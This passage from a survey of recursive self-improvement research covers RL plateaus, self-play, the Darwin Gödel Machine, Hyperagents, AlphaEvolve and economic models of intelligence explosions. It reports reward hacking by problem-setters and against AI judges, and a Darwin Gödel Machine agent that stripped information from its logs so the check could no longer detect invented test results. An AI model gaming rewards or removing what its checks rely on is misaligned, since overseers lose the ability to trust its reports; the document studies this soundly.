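Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The original model answered 25 of the hardest solvable problems in one set correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning, which suggests that its successes were not just lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Training a small model on a stronger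 model's reasoning did expand what it could solve, but that requires a stronger model.

DeepSeek's formula suggests that this is because ordinary training can't teach a model to solve a problem it never gets right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument, and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning ability.

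Other researchers have found new abilities in small, controlled settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that training in stages raised a model's success rate on one family of puzzles to 100%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practiced with, and calculations with structures they hadn't seen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models could learn to combine skills into new strategies through reinforcement learning, but only if they already had the basic skills.

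These results refute the general claim that reinforcement learning can't add ability, but they don't show that it usually does. Yue and colleagues' finding probably holds for the ordinary training they tested, which was modest by the standards of leading companies. Their largest model had 32 billion weights.

Greater reliability may be all that matters to a user, because a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Recursive self-improvement also needs new abilities, since a process that only makes existing ones reliable eventually runs out of abilities to work on. In November 2026, *Steer, Don't Tell* still treated the plateau as a problem to solve. Its method shows a copy of the model reference solutions to problems the model has never solved, then trains the model on the correct answers the copy produces, so someone again has to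 supply solutions.

### Self-set problems in 2026

A model might get past this plateau without outside solutions if it could set itself problems of exactly the right difficulty. In practice, such loops often stall quickly. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a failure to generate data the model can still learn from, and recommend adding outside information and new sources of tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar approach, in which a model writes its own questions and must answer them with a search engine.

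*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. If the only reward for setting a problem depends on how often the model solves it, the problem-setter learns to game the reward. In experiments with the proof language Lean, over 80% of the problems it set eventually required proving long statements of the form "this or that or that". The problems were about the right difficulty, but practicing on them didn't help the model with anything else.

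The remedy starts with a fixed list of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the model hasn't proved, one copy of the model writes an easier, related problem for a second copy to solve. Lean checks every proof. A third copy, called the Guide, scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. The first copy's reward is this score multiplied by one for difficulty, so a hard problem gets a low reward if it is tangled or irrelevant.

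A model with 7 billion weights eventually proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. The small model had an advantage because it trained on the same theorems, producing 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per theorem. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a more informative comparison. It had stalled with 1,346 theorems unproved after 4 million outputs, while training on self-set problems led the model to prove almost 10% of those after 8 million.

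The system still seems to have a limit, as the researchers' fitted curve levels off at 67.1% of the theorems, only slightly above the 65.5% without the Guide. People also chose the theorems and improved the Guide's instructions by reading the generated problems and telling it which flaws to mark down. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest theorems will require a Guide that also learns.

### Tasks that a program can't check

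No program can reliably score work such as essays and research plans. One substitute is majority voting, which rewards the answer a model gives most often. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which this helped at first, but long training ended in reward hacking and a sudden collapse in performance. Majority voting rewards a mistake if most of the model's answers contain it. A model can also increase its reward by giving the same answer every time.

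Another substitute is an AI judge. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek added rewards from a model that had learned to predict which answers an earlier DeepSeek model would rate higher. R1's scores on two tests of general helpfulness rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. These are large gains, but AI judges also scored both tests, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 training steps because it found that more steps could lead R1 to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

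*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that the judge's competence limits such rewards. Researchers are trying to train better judges, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the loop of setting and solving problems. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing. So far, the clearest sustained gains have still come from tasks whose answers can be checked exactly.

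Even an exact check may be too slow to use in training. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 improved little on its predecessor on those tasks. AI research often has the same problem, since testing a new training method can mean training a whole model with it.

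## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero learned by rules that people wrote and the programs could not change. Good's argument requires a machine that can also improve its own design. In 2003 a computer scientist described such a machine, which had to prove that each change would help before making it. In 2025 a group built one that tests its changes instead.

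### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and may start out fairly bad at it. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, which defines success. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life, from the present step *t* to the last step *T*:

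*u* = expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

The searcher generates possible rewrites along with proofs about them. The machine makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that

*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(leave the code as it is for now)

The right-hand side includes everything the current code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that only looks good in the short run. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher or even the utility function, but a new utility function must be better according to the old one. The machine's goals would therefore be very stable, which is an advantage only if people chose them well.

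The proof requirement makes this impractical. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some changes that would work. The time needed for the search is a bigger problem. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out small proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten instructions to choose from, a given 20-instruction program gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Even if that program needed only a single step, a computer running a billion steps a second would take about 3,000 years to get to it.

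Whether a new testing tool helps an agent built on a language model depends on how the model reacts to it, and nobody knows how to write axioms from which that reaction could be derived. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice.

Engineers adopt unproven improvements all the time, by trying them and measuring the result. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that the limits of proof shouldn't worry anyone because people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either.

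### Testing changes instead of proving them

The Darwin Gödel Machine works the way those engineers do. It starts with one simple coding agent, written in Python around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The agent can run commands, and it can view or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
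3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step matters because self-modification often goes wrong. Only 51% of the new agents could still edit code.

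The system picks parents at random, with probabilities proportional to this weight:

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solved half its tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solved 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. The rule gives agents with few offspring a chance because a change that lowers the score may make a better change possible later. The line of agents that led to the best result on one benchmark included two such drops in score, in rounds 4 and 56.

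### What it gained

In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on a sample of these problems rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The changes were the sort a good engineer might make. The agent could now view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results others had reproduced, though some commercial agents were still better.

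Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system switched off. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of at most 60 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Every edit builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Every edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

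The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion, because the agent making the edits never gets better. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full run. The 11-point difference is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But this version cost about $10,000 and the full run cost more than twice as much, so some of the difference may come from extra computation.

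Many of the gains carried over to new conditions. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run, and their results don't show that later rounds gained more than earlier ones.

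### A perfect score that meant nothing

Language models sometimes write that a test has passed when they haven't run it. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce this problem, and scored each new agent with an automatic check of its logs. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had removed information that the check needed, despite being told not to change that information. The model could still invent test results, but the check could no longer detect them.

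The agent may not have intended to cheat, since the edit also looks like ordinary tidying of the logs. Selection by score favors such an edit either way, and a fully automatic process would have reported this agent as its best result. Zhang and colleagues noticed the problem because they inspected the code and the archive had recorded every change. They had also hidden the check's code from the agents, and found that similar behavior was more common when they left it visible.

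The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, so nobody lost control of them. But the episode shows how self-modification can weaken oversight without a large gain in ability, because the agent could edit the logs that people relied on to judge it.

### Editing an agent's code and changing its model

The Darwin Gödel Machine took over most decisions about what to change, and automatic tests replaced human approval of each version. People still supplied the benchmark and the money, and the models it used had learned from human text. The system edited only the harness, the ordinary software around the model. It could not change the models' weights, the benchmark, the rule for selecting parents or the diagnosis step.

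The Polyglot results show how much the underlying model matters. The agents solved tasks with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent instead, its score rose from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than the score reached with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the self-modified code added only another 1.3 points.

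On SWE-bench, the code mattered far more. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting agent and 59.5% in the improved one. The starting agent's crude tools had apparently held back the stronger model's performance. Better code can let a model use more of the ability it already has, but once the model is using all of it, further gains require a better model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles Engelbart's project more than the machine I. J. Good imagined. A better file editor speeds up work on the next tool, as Engelbart's computer mouse did, but it doesn't make the model using it more capable.

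Editing code is much faster and cheaper than pretraining a model. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they did not try this because of the expense.

### Successors with more to edit

Several groups have since changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's promise from the results of all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its offspring do well. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a system that compares how agents from different lines handled the same task and uses the comparison to decide on the next edit. Researchers designed both of these improvements to the search. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) notes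 that this whole line of work explores designs for the harness.

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, went further with a system that can also edit its own improvement procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two agents in one program, one that does the task and one that rewrites both agents. The rewriting agent's only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code. The model, tasks, evaluator and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the selection rule in the main experiments.

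On Polyglot this gave no clear advantage. The score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. But programming is a special case, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at judging research papers doesn't improve that ability. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine typically ended with a score of zero, and reached 59% only after people had adapted its diagnosis step by hand. The new system reached 71% without that help, although the difference between 59% and 71% could be due to chance.

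Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing recursion directly, by comparing an early improver with a late one. They froze rewriting agents that had developed on paper review and on a robotics task, then gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents typically agreed with the human graders 63% of the time, while agents built by the original rewriting agent typically scored zero. The rewriting agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also failed this test.

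The successful rewriting agents had developed useful methods, such as recording scores from round to round and keeping notes. In one note, an agent wrote that an earlier change had gone too far, because the paper reviewer was now accepting 94% of papers.

This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving, and that the skill can transfer to a new subject. But the gap between 63% and zero exaggerates the effect. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. The head start from experience also mostly disappeared with time. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the rewriting agents keep changing, a system that started from scratch reached 61%, compared with 64% for one that started with the experienced agents. This difference could easily be chance, so experience didn't clearly raise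 the system's final score.

In a side experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for selecting parents. It began by choosing them at random, and in every run it soon reinvented a standard method for balancing promising options against untried ones. It averaged 0.49 over two tasks, compared with 0.43 for random selection and 0.53 for the human-designed rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

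In all these experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect the fixed tasks and evaluator may be responsible. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise observes that most self-improvement loops level off quickly, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside benchmarks to keep progressing.

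### An evaluator that also improves

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluator change too. The system divides the search into periods. In each period, a single AI judge grades all the agents while rival judges develop alongside them. At the end, the system compares the judges on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human-graded proofs. A rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on those examples, and the system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge.

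Without the fixed examples, the agents and judges could drift together toward work that only the judges rate highly. People therefore still decide what counts as good, but they no longer have to grade each new piece of work.

For programming, the system used the benchmark's tests and an AI code reviewer that improved during the search. Both searches in the table used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents that did the tasks ran at low reasoning effort, meaning the model did relatively little thinking before acting, while the agent that rewrote the code ran at high effort. The researchers then also tested the best programming agents at higher effort. The scores are for tasks not used in the search.

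| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple harness | Best agent, fixed evaluator | Best agent, improving reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with a fixed evaluator stalled while the other kept finding better agents, so a better evaluator postponed the plateau. But the improved code's advantage over the simple harness falls from 13 points when the model thinks at low effort to under 3 at high effort. Most of the search's gain at low effort could also be had by letting the model think more.

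The method may be more useful where no automatic test exists. A review panel accepted 40.5% of the papers written by the best agent from this search, and 21.8% of those from an agent developed with a fixed judge. These figures are weaker evidence than the programming scores because the reviewers were all AIs, and Iacob and colleagues found that one AI reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. They corrected this by rewarding new judges for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier judges had accepted.

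### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a similar search to improve programs other than itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database as starting points for later rounds.

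*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, describes some impressive discoveries, including a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. Another discovery sped up a routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the routine accounts for about a twentieth of it.

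Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's code changes, so this is a loop in which a model helped make its successors cheaper to train. The loop is weak. If every new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. Each generation takes months, and later savings would probably be harder to find. Cheaper training also doesn't make a model better at finding savings unless Google spends the money saved on a larger model or more training. Novikov and colleagues themselves describe the gains as moderate.

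The faster routine also worked on matrix sizes the search had not used, but gains don't always carry over so well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. But results on fresh data were often worse than the score AlphaEvolve was optimizing, and the researchers had to find out why before starting a larger run.

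Setting the goal can also take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a short program called autoresearch that applies the same idea to training a language model. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits the training code of a small model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise undoes it. It can run about 100 experiments in a night.

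Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a model he had already tuned by hand. It tried around 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. With that many attempts, some changes will look helpful by luck. If random variation made 3% of useless changes look helpful, 700 attempts would produce 21 false successes. Karpathy therefore tested the changes on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gains were therefore real and carried over to a larger model.

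An 11% saving from two days of unattended work is useful, but the process isn't recursive. The small model is far too weak to do the agent's job, and apart from any notes it keeps, the agent is no better at research after 700 experiments than it was at the start. There is therefore no particular reason to expect later rounds to gain more than earlier ones, and fewer easy improvements remain. The agent also builds only on the best version so far, a strategy that did worse than keeping the full archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The loop would become recursive if a company used such discoveries to train the agent's next underlying model.

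Researchers disagree about how close self-improving AI is. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, interviewed Zitong Yang, who had written a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and said, "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification." Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement. In July 2026 he put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has a financial interest in the subject as a founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million. His forecast also depends on a strict definition of "self-improving", since the Darwin Gödel Machine was already improving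 its own code in 2025.

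## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI can do more research, but research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Bostrom's formula, effort divided by difficulty, includes both effects but no method for measuring either. Since 2025, several researchers have borrowed equations from the economics of innovation, with quantities they can at least try to estimate.

### The growth equation

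In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology. Applied to AI, *A* is the efficiency of the software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. *L* is the amount of research labor, and *A* grows at the speed

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The constant *δ* sets the overall productivity of research. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 52%, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, a fixed team's yearly percentage gain falls by about 19% every time *A* doubles.

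A team of fixed size therefore slows down, and if β is 0.3, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Industries can keep progress steady by adding researchers, as Bloom and others found in semiconductors.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then the compute available for running AI researchers, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

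d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Every improvement in *A* now also adds labor. If λ equals β, the exponent 1 + λ − β is 1, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and growth is faster than exponential, even with a fixed number of chips. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

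| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent of *A* | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Second doubling | 4.9 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.3 years | 5 years | 15 years |

With β at 0.3, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With β at 0.9, *A* grows forever, but at a falling percentage rate. The decline in research productivity that Thorstad emphasizes occurs in all three columns, but it outweighs the extra labor only in the last.

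The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses *r* for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. In the β = 0.3 column, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but an *r* of 1.3 means different things in different papers. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

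The ratio *r* is useful because researchers can estimate it from historical records of software efficiency and research effort. When research effort grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, so *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

Ord adds that an equation for efficiency describes a growing number of AI researchers who are no cleverer than the first ones, rather than an *intelligence* explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

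### Estimates from past progress

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. They collected estimates of *r* from several fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produced most of these estimates.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
| --- | --- |
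| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image recognizer to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of people publishing on the subject. The number of authors is only a rough measure of research effort, and the estimate's range extends below 1. The estimate is also based on the compute needed to train a model, while the equation uses the compute needed to run one. The figure of 4 for algorithms in general is even less reliable. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain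 of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

These estimates leave out improvements that make AI more capable rather than more efficient, so Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the imagined AI researchers, unlike past researchers, would not get more compute every year. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming nobody acts to prevent it.

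Even if *r* is below the threshold of 1, software could improve quickly in the short run. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson thought this was about as fast as leading AI systems were already improving in 2025 with the help of new hardware. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months. Progress would hit a limit before then, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

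### A forecast of how fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a forecast. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. They then ran many simulations with different values for three main quantities:

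- **The initial speed-up.** With 900 times the labor, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, *r*.** They range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software could still become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient. As it approaches the limit, *r* falls to zero.

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because the AIs duplicate one another's work and share the same compute for experiments. A simple calculation with the model's middle values gives a factor of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 for having them think 30 times as fast, which multiply to about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AIs would already have found some of the easy improvements.

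The forecast expresses the results in years of AI progress at recent rates:

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely hold a thought together, from the first version of ChatGPT.

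The median for *r* rests on one measurement and a good deal of judgment. Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining, such as better harnesses | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
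| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the first row is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, their final estimate would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold.

Their forecast is more robust than this suggests, because it depends more on the initial jump in speed than on the feedback loop. With the median values, each doubling of the software takes only about 3% less time than the last. But the initial eightfold speed-up produces eight years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this equals four years of AI progress even if the pace never rises again. The more dramatic outcomes require a high *r* and a distant limit.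 They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a company had 900 times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

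How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A common formula for the research effort, *R*, that comes from labor and compute together is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with *σ* = 1/(1 − ρ)

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *R* = √(*L* × *C*). The table shows how research effort changes when labor grows and compute for experiments stays fixed.

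| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *σ* = 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| *σ* = 1 | 3.2 times | 30 times | no limit |
| *σ* = 2 | 4.3 times | 240 times | no limit |

If *σ* is below 1, compute caps the pace of research no matter how many AI researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden assume that *σ* is 1, so compute slows the loop but doesn't cap it. The slowdown arises because labor has an exponent α of only about 0.5, which changes the condition for acceleration to λα > β. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, this alone reduces *r* from 2 to 1.

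Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model and got contradictory results. Labor and compute replace each other easily in the first version, but hardly at all in the second, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models.

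The contradiction comes from an unsettled question about research. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the company can run ten times as many experiments of that size on its existing chips. Eth and Davidson add that researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run once its result is clear.

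Some ideas work only at large scale. Cunningham et al. report a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the useful experiments are always nearly as big as the best current model, more efficient training doesn't help research much, because companies use the saved compute to build bigger models and the experiments grow with them.

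Researchers at AI companies seem less worried about compute than this argument might suggest. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of fast AI progress, they said that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by about 40%. But they were guessing the effect of a tenfold cut in compute, and the scenario involves a 900-fold increase in labor. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets and measure the results. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

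### A test of whether the loop sustains itself

Most of these models begin after AI has taken over all the research. In July 2026, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) presented a model that also applies while people still do much of it. They work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and wrote the full paper with seven other economists. They avoid the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" and ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. This happens if

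(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. More efficient software leads to a more capable model, which adds research effort, which makes the software more efficient again. For a small initial improvement in efficiency, the product of the factors is the ratio of the resulting improvement to the initial one, so a product above 1 means the resulting improvement is larger.

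Cunningham and colleagues estimated the factors as follows:

1. **Return to research: about 1.** Software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. This factor is *r* under another name.
2. **Effect of efficiency on capability: about 6.5.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the software raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
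3. **Effect of capability on research effort: unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, this factor has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

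To see how close the real figure is to the threshold, Cunningham et al. started from February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that time, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching it would take a roughly tenfold gain.

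The 9% figure is probably too high for the period as a whole, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated and because people's work is only one of the inputs to research. But the figure is an average over a year or more in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but Cunningham et al. also list an estimate of a tenfold increase. All else equal, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% a point would exceed. But if companies have recently increased their research effort much faster than threefold a year, as their heavy use of AI for coding suggests, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first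 draft. They also didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks they examined, so they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

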